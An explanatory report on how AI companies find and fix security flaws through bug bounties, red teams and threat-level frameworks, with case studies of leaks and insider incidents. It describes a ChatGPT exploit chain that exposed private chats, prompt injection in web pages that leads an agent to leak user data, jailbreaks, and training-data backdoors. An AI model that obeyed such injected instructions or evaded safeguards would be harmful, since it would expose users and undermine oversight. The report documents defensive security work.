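# Bug bounties, dedicated red teams and government coordination in securing AI companies

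## What attackers want from AI companies, and who is paid to look for the way in

Criminals, competitors and foreign governments want what advanced AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta hold: trained models, the research behind them and users' private conversations. Protecting these is mostly ordinary computer security, which depends on finding each weakness before an intruder does. A company can run a *bug bounty*, a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report under published rules. It can also pay a *red team* to imitate an attacker pursuing a goal, which tests whether the company notices an intrusion as well as whether its software is secure. Some companies do both, and governments run their own tests or require them.

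A *flaw*, or vulnerability, is a weakness in software, configuration or procedure that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A single flaw is often of little use to an intruder, so intruders combine several into an *attack chain*. For example, a guessed password might open a contractor's account, which gives access to an internal document containing the address of an unprotected server.

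### What there is to steal or damage

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running one. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also escapes the company's monitoring and restrictions on use, which makes weights attractive to criminals who want help with break-ins and to states that want the same help on a larger scale. One advantage for the defender is that the largest models' weights take up terabytes, so a company can watch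 for a transfer of that size or cap the rate at which data leaves its servers.

Unlike model weights, research ideas can be stolen without copying large files. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier work to techniques and design know-how. They note that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call, and that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method improves every model the thief later trains, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. But using the method takes chips, data and engineers, so it is worth most to a rival or to a state with its own AI industry. A criminal gang could do little with it except sell it.

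Customer conversations are more useful to criminals than to rival companies. A criminal can use them for fraud or blackmail without needing chips to run a model. A foreign intelligence service might search them for what a particular official or engineer has been asking. A rival company would get some customer names but would risk serious legal trouble. Internal messages are useful mainly because they show which systems exist, what the staff call them and who has access, although at a research company they also contain research ideas.

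An attacker may also want to alter a company's systems without stealing anything. Someone who can change the company's code could plant a backdoor, spoil a training run or send customers malicious software in a routine update. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* report that the hackers who broke into Google could alter source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a variant specific to AI, in which an adversary tampers with training data so that the finished model leaks secrets when given a certain input. For a state, this kind of access may be worth more than a copy of the weights, because it can outlast the current model.

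### Attacker classes and security levels

How much defence a company needs depends on who is coming. RAND's researchers sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind an operation, which they call operational capacity (OC) categories. With the help of 32 interviewed experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, they then compiled 38 methods for getting at a model's weights and estimated which classes could carry out each one. Five *security levels*, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes, so that a system at SL3 can likely stop attackers of class OC3. Each level includes every measure of the levels below it. Testing by outsiders enters the scale at SL2 and grows more demanding from there. (A zero-day, in the last row, is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

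| Class and level | Typical attackers | People, time and budget | Testing added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Internal reviews |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Mandatory external reviews; bug bounty and similar programmes |
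| OC3, SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access | Ongoing penetration tests, including of buildings; a well-funded elite external red team with access to design and code |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Red-teaming of every interface to the weights; trial attempts to copy the weights out |
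| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | An active search for zero-days and other crucial flaws |

RAND groups disgruntled researchers with crime syndicates in the OC3 row because defending against either takes a similar investment, though only some of the measures are the same. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

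The table also looks more exact than the knowledge behind it. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state that had made the theft a top priority. The definition of SL5 reflects this disagreement by requiring only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and in 2024 RAND judged even that out of reach. Strong protection in one area also doesn't make up for a gap in another, as when a company has excellent software security but an employee takes a bribe.

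The 2026 extension is mainly about that last point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, drew up a parallel five-level scale for research ideas and listed 44 ways of stealing them. The experts ranked human spying as the highest-priority threat, though much of it happens without a spy, such as when an engineer talks too freely at a conference. Several methods were rated feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords or misconfigured systems and social engineering, which means tricking staff into giving access. The main defence is to divide knowledge so that few people hold all of it. This becomes onerous at the upper levels, which require shielded rooms, travel restrictions and eventually a ban on remote work on protected ideas.

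Others have begun to turn SL5's list of measures into designs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set requirements for AI data centres at that level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built facilities with one-way data links, though these would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

### Where the leading companies stand

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights hosted on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that nobody publicly states the companies' security levels. Any figure is therefore an outsider's estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 but cites no audit. Its evidence of progress beyond SL3 comes from Anthropic's own February 2026 risk report. The report describes a rule that only approved programs may run, which is an SL4 measure,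 and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic enforces those limits in the network, whereas SL4 requires them in hardware. The essay also lists a series of security lapses as counterevidence, several of them at Anthropic.

SL3 may be too high a rating. The speaker in *Security* says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though companies will probably scale this back. RAND's scale requires weights to be kept on servers from SL2 upwards, so a company that does this would fall short of SL2 on that point alone.

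Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was gloomier in tone, telling the news site Vox, "If China wants to get the stuff, China will get the stuff." The quotation comes from Nelson's *Nvidia's Spy Scandal Shows How Easily America's AI Secrets Could Slip Out*, a summary written with the help of AI tools. It is consistent with the SL3 estimate, because a company at SL3 has defences against criminals and its own staff but cannot credibly claim to stop a leading intelligence agency.

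### Intrusions, leaks and insider cases

No leading AI company has publicly confirmed that an intruder broke in and copied a model's weights, but weights have leaked. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a company permanently lost control of the weights of one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

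In 2023, an outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service, according to a Reuters report that The Indian Express carried in late 2026. If staff discussed GPT-4 in those channels, any employee's login would have been enough to get the details.

The insider case best established in court concerns Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former employee named Ding on charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. When it announced the charges in 2024, the Justice Department described the material as the building blocks of Google's supercomputing data centres, so Ding took knowledge of how to build the machines that train models.

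In March 2026, a misconfigured website system at Anthropic revealed the existence of Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. Later that month, the company accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that a handful of people in a private chat group gained access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location by combining that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had earlier taken from the training start-up Mercor. Bloomberg reported that the group kept using the model, though not for attacks.

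Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Even if every reported detail is right, the group used a model on somebody else's servers, where the owner can cut off access, and nobody has reported that the group copied the model's weights. David Lindner, security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a chat group could get in, China already had. He inferred this from how easy the access looked and offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

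The most recent case involved a hidden audio recorder rather than hacking in the usual sense. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found the thumb-sized device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company disclosed the discovery in October, after federal agents had arrested one of its engineers, a Saudi national, and it has dismissed him. Prosecutors allege that he planted the recorder and that a bag he left unattended held a second one. They also allege that he got advice from AI chatbots on building and hiding the planted recorder, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI conference room* (2026). He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*.

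A foreign role remains unproven. In a court filing, prosecutors describe regular contact between the engineer and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. His lawyer denies any foreign plot, and National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the authorities have not publicly established that any recording reached a foreign government. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). That statement does not cover what people said in the meeting room about research and plans, which is the information most at risk there.

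Spies may also apply for jobs at AI companies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, in a filing with the American securities regulator ahead of its stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that people using false identities had sought work there. In response to this threat, OpenAI has put turnstiles and screened-off areas in its offices, and Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own staff.

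### Warnings from inside OpenAI

Some former employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board, some before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and that several came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. According to the report in The Indian Express, they complained that OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see the workings of many projects unrelated to their own job. They also said that staff kept research documents on Slack and on GitHub, a service for storing code, and that researchers modified the sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running software) in which they stress-tested new models, but nobody regularly checked the changes for flaws.

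Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, wrote a memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and showed it to some board members after that year's breach. Will DePue, who resigned in April 2026, later wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

OpenAI disputes part of this, saying that its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository contains no weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. But the anonymous complaints are harder to discount because outside researchers from the firm Hacktron got into that same shared repository in July 2026, a few months before another firm, Cathedral Systems, reached internal messages at Anthropic. OpenAI's management seems to have taken the problem seriously. One of Reuters' sources said that a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's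 production engineers to security infrastructure in August.

The sprawling repository shows why a weakness is not safe just because it is old. Its size may once have deterred intruders, who would have needed weeks to find anything valuable in it, but AI agents can now read it for them.

### Who looks for flaws, and on what terms

A company that wants others to search its systems for flaws can use four common arrangements. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* is a published channel and set of rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. A *bug bounty* adds a standing offer of payment. A *penetration test* is a time-limited, contracted search for flaws in a named set of systems. A *red team* works toward a goal, such as copying a model's weights, by any route a real attacker might take.

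| | Who searches | What they may touch | What earns the money | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure policy | Anyone who comes across a flaw | The systems that the policy names | Usually nothing | The company; often the public after a fix |
| Bug bounty | Outsiders who accept the rules, sometimes by invitation only | The systems and methods that the rules allow | Each valid flaw, with more for severe ones | The company and any firm that runs the programme; the public if the rules permit |
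| Penetration test | Testers under contract | A fixed list of systems, for a fixed time | The testers' time, whatever they find | The client, in a private report |
| Red team | A team of employees or contractors | Software, staff and buildings, within agreed limits | Salary or fee for pursuing the goal | A few managers at first, then the defenders |

In practice these categories overlap, and some firms sell penetration tests as red team exercises. The column on money is the best guide to how each group behaves. Bounty hunters earn nothing for confirming that a system is sound, so they look where flaws are likely and well rewarded. Penetration testers get the same fee whether or not they find flaws. A red team that has found one good route to its goal has little reason to list all the others.

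A programme's *scope* is the set of systems its rules allow researchers to test and the methods they may use. *Triage* means checking incoming reports for validity, duplication and severity. Under *coordinated disclosure*, whoever finds a flaw first tells those who can fix it, and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay. A *safe harbour* is a promise or legal rule that good-faith research within set limits won't be punished.

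*Model red teaming* is easily confused with red teaming, but it tests a model's behaviour for harmful or manipulable outputs. A red team might phone an engineer while posing as the company's help desk, use the password she gives away to reach the servers that hold a model's weights, and note how long the security staff take to react. Someone doing model red teaming might ask a chatbot in twenty different wordings how to grow a dangerous virus, and record which wordings get past its refusals. Programmers can often fix a software flaw with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of models have no known fix.

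Cybersecurity red teaming and AI model red teaming have had little to do with each other. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) drew on a review of 69 papers about the first and 99 about the second. None of the 69 recorded a red team exploiting an AI component, and none of the 99 mentioned scanning a network or breaking in through ordinary software. Sinha and colleagues want the two merged because, they argue, attackers exploit the weakest point, whether it is in the AI or in ordinary software. Opponents reply that AI differs enough from other software to need its own reporting centres and bounties, and that rules made for conventional computer security would hold back a young field. The argument for merging is strongest for flaws that fall within both kinds of work. RAND's list of attack methods includes one such flaw, prompt-triggered code execution, in which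 an attacker types a message to a model and the software around the model runs a program of the attacker's choosing on the company's own machines.

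## How a bug bounty works at an AI company

In October 2026 the security firm Parameter discovered that a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation could expose the private conversations of anyone who opened it. Parameter reported the flaw to OpenAI's bug bounty on 18 October, and OpenAI fixed it by the 26th and paid $5,000. Each stage of the bounty worked roughly as intended, though the payment was small for such a serious flaw.

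OpenAI runs its bounty on Bugcrowd, and Anthropic runs one on HackerOne. These commercial platforms host programmes for many companies, register researchers and pass their reports to the companies.

### What Parameter found

ChatGPT users can publish a conversation as a link. The conversation may include a preview of a web page whose code anyone could have written, so ChatGPT runs the preview in a frame with a separate web address. Punto Informatico's *ChatGPT* explains that this sandbox stops code in the frame from reaching the main page, where the visitor is logged in.

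Parameter put an interactive mathematical graph into the same conversation. To display the graph, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, an outside software library with an on-screen keyboard for typing formulas, into the main page. The keyboard accepted messages from other windows without checking who had sent them, and inserted any web code they contained into the page. Code in the preview could therefore send more code to the keyboard, and the browser would run it as part of ChatGPT.

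Once there, the attacker's code could list the visitor's conversations, open ones the visitor had never shared and send extracts to an outside server, according to Infobae. It could also take actions in the visitor's account. In Parameter's first version, the victim had to press a preview button, but a later version opened the preview automatically, so following the link was enough. The menow.fr article *ChatGPT : un lien piégé pouvait exposer des conversations privées* points out that checking the address would not have helped, because the link led to the real ChatGPT site.

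### From report to publication

A researcher first checks which systems are in scope. OpenAI's programme covered ChatGPT, logins, subscriptions and plugins when it opened in 2023, according to GBHackers. The rules also limit how researchers may test those systems. An older version of OpenAI's rules on Bugcrowd, from when the top reward was $20,000, requires researchers to use only their own accounts. Anyone who comes across other people's data must stop testing, report the flaw at once and delete all copies. Parameter kept within these limits by running its attack between accounts it controlled, so it could show that private chats were readable without reading a stranger's.

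Anthropic's May 2026 rules require a report to include steps that its staff can reproduce and a working proof of concept, which is a demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Researchers must also attach their HackerOne name to every request they send to Anthropic's systems, which makes their traffic easier to tell apart from an attacker's. Each report should describe one flaw, unless the researcher needs several to show the damage. Parameter's attack would have qualified for that exception, since the preview did no harm without the keyboard.

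The company then triages the report. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. OpenAI reproduced Parameter's attack and rated its severity on Bugcrowd's scale, which runs from P1, the most severe, to P5, which earns no reward. OpenAI can change a rating at its sole discretion based on how likely it thinks the flaw is to cause harm, and it promises a detailed explanation when it lowers one. It raised Parameter's flaw from P2 to P1 on 21 October.

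That change probably increased Parameter's reward substantially. GBHackers lists the 2023 reward bands as $1,000 to $2,000 for P2 and $2,000 to $6,500 for P1. If OpenAI still used those bands in October 2026, the higher rating more than tripled Parameter's ordinary maximum reward, and the $5,000 it received was towards the top of the P1 band.

Publication is the last stage. Researchers must keep the details secret until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which the team aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Parameter published much sooner, on 28 October, two days after the fix. Some flaws also get a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI reserves the number privately, lists it on its website when the flaw is disclosed and credits the reporter on request.

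MathLive's developers changed the shared keyboard's default settings on 31 October, three days after Parameter published its report. ChatGPT's users were safe by then, but any other website that combined the old keyboard with untrusted content in a similar way could have been attacked with the published method for three days before the library's new default was available.

### What the rules leave out

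OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ most on pay, publication and the methods they forbid. The OpenAI column below combines its older Bugcrowd rules with the rewards it announced in November 2026.

| | OpenAI's security bounty | Anthropic's security bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $100,000 for an exceptional finding, or about $172,000 with bonuses | No general scale in the rules; $100 for some minor cases |
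| Several reports of one flaw | Credit for the first report that leads to a change | Payment for the first reproducible report only |
| What a model says | Excluded, unless it has a verifiable effect on the security of a covered service | Excluded, with a separate email address for such reports |
| Other exclusions | Running code inside ChatGPT's sandbox | Deceiving staff, physical entry, help from insiders, overloading a service, hijacking outside components |
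| Publication | After permission, which OpenAI aims to give within 90 days | After written confirmation, with no deadline of Anthropic's own |

Anthropic's bug bounty excludes many of the methods that real intruders use against AI companies. It would not have paid a researcher for hiding a recorder in a meeting room, as prosecutors say an engineer did at OpenAI, or for taking a job under a false name. It also would not have paid the chat group that reportedly reached Claude Mythos Preview with the help of a contractor's access. But a bounty hunter could have found and reported the misconfigured website system that revealed the model's existence.

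These limits are sensible because if a company invited anyone to trick its employees or break into its offices, people would get hurt, and guards could not tell researchers from burglars. A company that wants to test those routes needs testers it has chosen and can supervise.

Bug bounties partly cover third-party software. OpenAI paid for a flaw in MathLive because it exposed ChatGPT users. Anthropic excludes dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes control of an outside component that a company's software uses. It also generally pays nothing for a well-known flaw in third-party software until a patch has been available for 30 days. If Anthropic coordinates a fix that another organisation makes, it may pay $100. The reward for something like the MathLive flaw in an Anthropic product might therefore vary greatly depending on who fixed it.

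Anthropic's exclusions include "account takeovers", with attempts to guess the passwords of other people's accounts given as an example. Read literally, this oddly broad exclusion would rule out the kind of flaw that Parameter found. Anthropic probably means attacks on strangers' accounts, since it reserves discretion over the whole list, but a researcher deciding what to work on for a month might not want to depend on that.

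OpenAI also tries to keep out reports about ChatGPT's answers, under a heading that reads "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT." It pays nothing for getting the model to say something offensive or pretend to reveal a secret. It also pays nothing for getting ChatGPT to run Python code, because that is an intended feature and the code runs in a sandbox. Researchers who think they have escaped the sandbox must include the output of a command that identifies the machine. The rules show what that output looks like inside the sandbox, so researchers can check before reporting.

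A bug bounty limited to a company's products can still uncover a way into the systems behind them. SecurityWeek describes how a researcher named Krut used a flaw in ChatGPT to query an internal service of Microsoft's Azure cloud, where OpenAI was running ChatGPT. That service could have issued him an access token, which works like a temporary password and could have let him into OpenAI's underlying cloud infrastructure. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and quickly patched it.

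### OpenAI's price rise of November 2026

Most early rewards were small. Fortune (2023) reported soon after the launch that researchers had found 14 flaws for an average payment of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, and the largest was $6,500. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reported that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions by March 2025, which works out to about nine a month.

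That month OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000, but only for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. A year and a half later, Parameter's flaw earned only $5,000, although it could expose a user's whole chat history. The developer Simon Willison thought this could be low for a flaw with such wide potential reach, Infobae reports.

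Meta had paid twice as much for a simpler flaw. In December 2024 the researcher Sandeep Hodkasia noticed that Meta AI gave each prompt and its response an identifying number. Meta's servers did not check who was asking, so he could change the number and get somebody else's prompt and response. Meta fixed the flaw in January 2025 and paid him $10,000, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts*. Hodkasia's method needed no action by the victim, which may have increased his reward, but it did not let him act in anyone's account.

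OpenAI announced a new scale on 2 November 2026, five days after Parameter published. On average, the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now reach $30,000. The base for an exceptional finding is still at most $100,000, so any increase there comes from bonuses that multiply one another. Punto Informatico gives OpenAI's example of a researcher who reports an exceptional flaw in a recently launched feature:

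$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

The first multiplier is for testing something OpenAI has prioritized, and the second is for a high-quality report. The third is for the highest of five loyalty tiers, called "31337", a hacker spelling of "elite". Punto Informatico does not give the loyalty multiplier, but it can be calculated from the total.

OpenAI's other example is a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the reward rises from $6,500 to $51,577, and notes that both examples are illustrations, not payments OpenAI has made. The new reward equals the $30,000 maximum base with the same three bonuses applied. The base alone is about 4.6 times the old reward, and the bonuses bring the total to nearly eight times. A newcomer who sends an excellent report about an older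 feature could get at most $34,500.

The new scale should also help Parameter. OpenAI promised to top up rewards paid in the 30 days before the announcement if they would have been higher under the new ranges, and it applies the new ranges to any report still awaiting payment. Parameter sent its report 15 days before the announcement, so it qualifies whether or not it has already been paid. If OpenAI treats the flaw as critical and awards the maximum base reward, the top-up would be $25,000, before any loyalty bonus.

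### The hunter's calculation

A bounty hunter must decide whether to start looking before knowing if there is anything to find. Ignoring reputation and enjoyment, the calculation is:

expected pay = reward × chance of finding a flaw × chance of being first × chance of acceptance − cost of the work

Each chance applies only if the previous step succeeded. The hunter pays the cost whether or not the search finds anything, and many searches find nothing.

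Suppose that a hunter plans to spend three weeks looking for a critical flaw in ChatGPT and could earn $6,000 in that time from other work. The hunter puts the chance of finding one at 10 per cent, the chance of being first at 70 per cent and the chance of acceptance at 80 per cent. Multiplied together, these give a 5.6 per cent chance of being paid. A $5,000 reward is then worth $280 on average, and a $30,000 reward $1,680, so the hunter loses money at either price. (The figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others.)

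The larger reward of $30,000 does make the search worthwhile for someone more skilled, since the hunter breaks even with a 20 per cent chance of being paid. At $5,000, the hunter would lose money on three weeks of work even if success were certain. A company that pays $5,000 for such flaws will hear mainly from people who find them quickly, who live where living costs are lower or who want something besides money.

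Publicity may have been worth more to Parameter than the reward, since news sites in at least three languages covered its report. A security firm can use that attention to win clients, so it benefits more than an individual with a full-time job elsewhere.

Bonuses also influence where people look for flaws. OpenAI pays up to 30 per cent more for flaws in features it wants tested, including newly launched ones. Anthropic treats features in preview or beta as "non-core" for their first month, presumably at lower rates. OpenAI's approach draws more people to new code before outsiders have examined it, while Anthropic's avoids paying full price for mistakes that its own engineers may be about to correct. But attackers have no reason to wait a month, so OpenAI's approach looks better for features that already handle customers' data.

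AI tools make it easier for bounty hunters to search for flaws and raise their chance of finding one, but everyone else has the tools too, which lowers the chance of being first. Anthropic has said that when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Hunters also compete with the company itself. In a project called Defense Factory, OpenAI's engineers use its models to find flaws and test fixes. Outsiders will increasingly be left with the flaws that these tools miss.

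A hunter could also sell to someone other than the company. Brokers that buy working attacks for governments have advertised more than $1 million for a way into a phone, far more than OpenAI offers for any flaw. But a phone attack can keep working on every handset whose owner hasn't installed the patch, whereas OpenAI can fix its website for all users at once. A flaw in ChatGPT is therefore riskier to buy, because it could suddenly become worthless. A spy who wanted one official's conversations might still pay well over $5,000 for a method that only had to work once. The November increase narrows the gap between OpenAI's bounty and outside offers for an honest researcher who is short of money, but it won't do much to change the behavior of people who were never going to tell OpenAI.

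### Duplicates, disputed ratings and secrecy

Researchers commonly go unpaid for good work because their reports are duplicates. Under Anthropic's rules, a researcher who independently finds a flaw a day after somebody else gets no money, and several flaws with the same underlying cause earn a single reward. In May 2026 Anthropic said it was already working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the prompt that asks the user's permission before Claude Code runs a command. It still wanted reports of such flaws but said it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix was going to cover them.

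Refusing to pay for duplicate reports keeps the company from paying repeatedly for the same repair, and it keeps friends from profiting by reporting each other's findings. But only the company can see the earlier reports or its internal plan, so a researcher who is told that a flaw is a duplicate usually has to take the company's word for it.

Severity disputes have a similar cause, since the company that sets the rating also pays the reward. Parameter's rating went up, so the process does not always favour the company. But the rating alone does not determine the reward. In *URGENT* (2026), the independent researcher Uzonyi gives his own account of a ChatGPT report that Bugcrowd reopened and that ended with a P1 rating. He received $2,000, the bottom of the old P1 band and less than half of Parameter's reward. Differences between the two flaws may justify the gap, but outsiders cannot tell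 from the ratings.

Uzonyi also identifies a problem specific to AI companies, which he calls "hallucination–breach ambiguity". When a chatbot displays what looks like another customer's private information, it may have leaked real data or made the information up. OpenAI's bounty excludes invented answers, and someone sorting through hundreds of worthless screenshots could easily dismiss a real leak along with them. The only way to be sure is to compare the text with the company's records, which the researcher has no right to see.

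According to Uzonyi, OpenAI had not yet cleared the details for publication as of July 2026 because it was still analysing the flaw after the fix. It had authorised him to say only that he had "successfully submitted a bug bounty report and received an award". Terms like these make it harder for bug hunters to build a reputation, which is part of their reward, because they cannot describe what they found. In 2025 another researcher, writing as requilence, urged companies to stop using bounty portal rules to restrict what researchers disclose.

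The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest before it is fixed, when publication would give attackers a working method. After that, the case depends on whether anyone else still has to act. OpenAI can update ChatGPT without its users doing anything, so it has few reasons to keep a repaired flaw secret for months. A longer wait makes more sense when the flaw is in a component that other websites also use, as with MathLive.

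Researchers who find a flaw in Anthropic's own systems must wait for written confirmation before they publish it. In its rules, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but it sets no deadline for giving that confirmation. It could reasonably accept one, since it sets a deadline for other software makers. From January 2027 it will normally give them 30 days, down from 90, to fix serious flaws that its models have found before it publishes the flaws.

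### The flood of AI-written reports

In January 2026 the developers of curl, a free tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty. According to Clubic, they had been receiving a growing number of unreliable reports, many generated with AI. After a similar influx, GitHub kept its bounty but split it into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*).

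These reports keep coming because senders can profit even when companies reject almost all of them. Suppose someone uses a chatbot to produce 1,000 plausible reports at a cost of $1 each, and companies accept one. At a reward of $500 the sender loses $500, but at $5,000 the sender makes $4,000. If an engineer takes 20 minutes to reject each bad report, the companies spend about 333 hours on the other 999. The companies therefore bear most of the cost, and a higher reward makes sending such reports more attractive.

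Ending the payments, as curl's developers did, removes this incentive, but it also removes one for careful researchers, who may move to projects that pay. This probably suits a free software project better than it would suit OpenAI, which can afford to hire people to read reports and holds data that attackers badly want.

A private scheme lets a company choose researchers with a good record, but bounties are useful partly because a stranger may notice a bug, and a private scheme excludes strangers. GitHub's two schemes are a compromise, since newcomers can still send reports and researchers in the private scheme can avoid the queue.

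Asking for better evidence does less harm to newcomers. Anthropic may close a report as "Not Applicable" if it comes from an automated scanner or an AI tool and is false or only theoretical. Researchers can still use AI tools, but they are responsible for checking the output. Every report also needs a working proof of concept, so submitting large numbers of guesses takes much more work, while a researcher who has found a real flaw has usually built most of that proof already.

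OpenAI now pays a 15 per cent bonus for a reliable proof, which shows its engineers when an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much damage it does. Clubic notes that OpenAI does not explicitly present its new rules as a response to AI-written reports. The bonus alone would not discourage such reports much, because people can still submit guesses without it. Since OpenAI has also raised the basic rewards, it may get more worthless reports along with the good ones unless its triage staff reject unproven claims quickly.

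### Bounties for model misbehaviour

OpenAI keeps most complaints about its models out of that bounty. According to its security rules, these problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and addressing one often takes substantial research.

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not count as security flaws. OpenAI says its safety and security teams both review submissions and may move them between the two programmes. Much of the new programme concerns agents, AI systems that browse websites, run programs or take other actions for a user. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it sends the user's private information to the attacker. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*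 (2026). The threshold is needed because a model may respond differently to the same text each time, whereas Parameter's attack depended on ordinary code that behaves predictably.

The programme also covers outputs that reveal confidential information about a model's reasoning, and ways of evading account bans. It generally excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. A jailbreak that produces only rude language or easily searchable information earns nothing, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns* explains. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix.

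OpenAI (2026) runs a separate bounty programme for the most dangerous jailbreaks. In July 2026 it turned a temporary bounty on biological risks into a permanent private one and doubled the reward to $50,000. This is more than the maximum base reward for a critical flaw in ChatGPT, even after the November increase. To win the full amount, a researcher must find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats all the company's biology safeguards in a test it has prepared.

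Anthropic's equivalent is also private. In May 2025 Anthropic replaced an earlier programme with one for testing its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous requests and answers, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Researchers apply to join, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may say publicly that the programme exists and that they take part, according to *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*.

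These arrangements can be criticized for making acceptance opaque. The company chooses who may take part, and OpenAI also has discretion over whether a partial success earns anything. Rejected applicants learn little about why they were turned down, and the public depends largely on the company to learn how often its safeguards failed. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons could help someone build a weapon. But a company can still publish how it selects researchers, how many reports it receives and how many it pays for.

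## How a dedicated red team works

A company can let its red team use methods that Anthropic's bounty forbids, such as deceiving staff and entering buildings, because it has chosen the team's members and can call them off. Most of the defenders don't know about the operation, so managers can find out whether the defenders would notice a real intruder.

### Planning an operation

Managers first choose the goal. At an AI company, this might be to reach a store of model weights and show that the team could have copied them. To test this without having the team take the real weights, the company can put a worthless file of the same size beside them and see whether the team gets it past the limits on outgoing data. If the goal were different, such as changing the code that trains the next model, the team would target other systems and other staff.

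The team then studies how an attacker who might want the same thing usually gets in and how long it stays. A criminal gang may buy a stolen password and leave within days, while a state agency may wait months for one administrator to log in. A red team can copy an attacker's methods more easily than its resources. A large company could afford a team on the scale of RAND's OC3 attackers but not one on the scale of OC5, so a red team's failure to reach the weights is only weak evidence that the most capable states would fail too.

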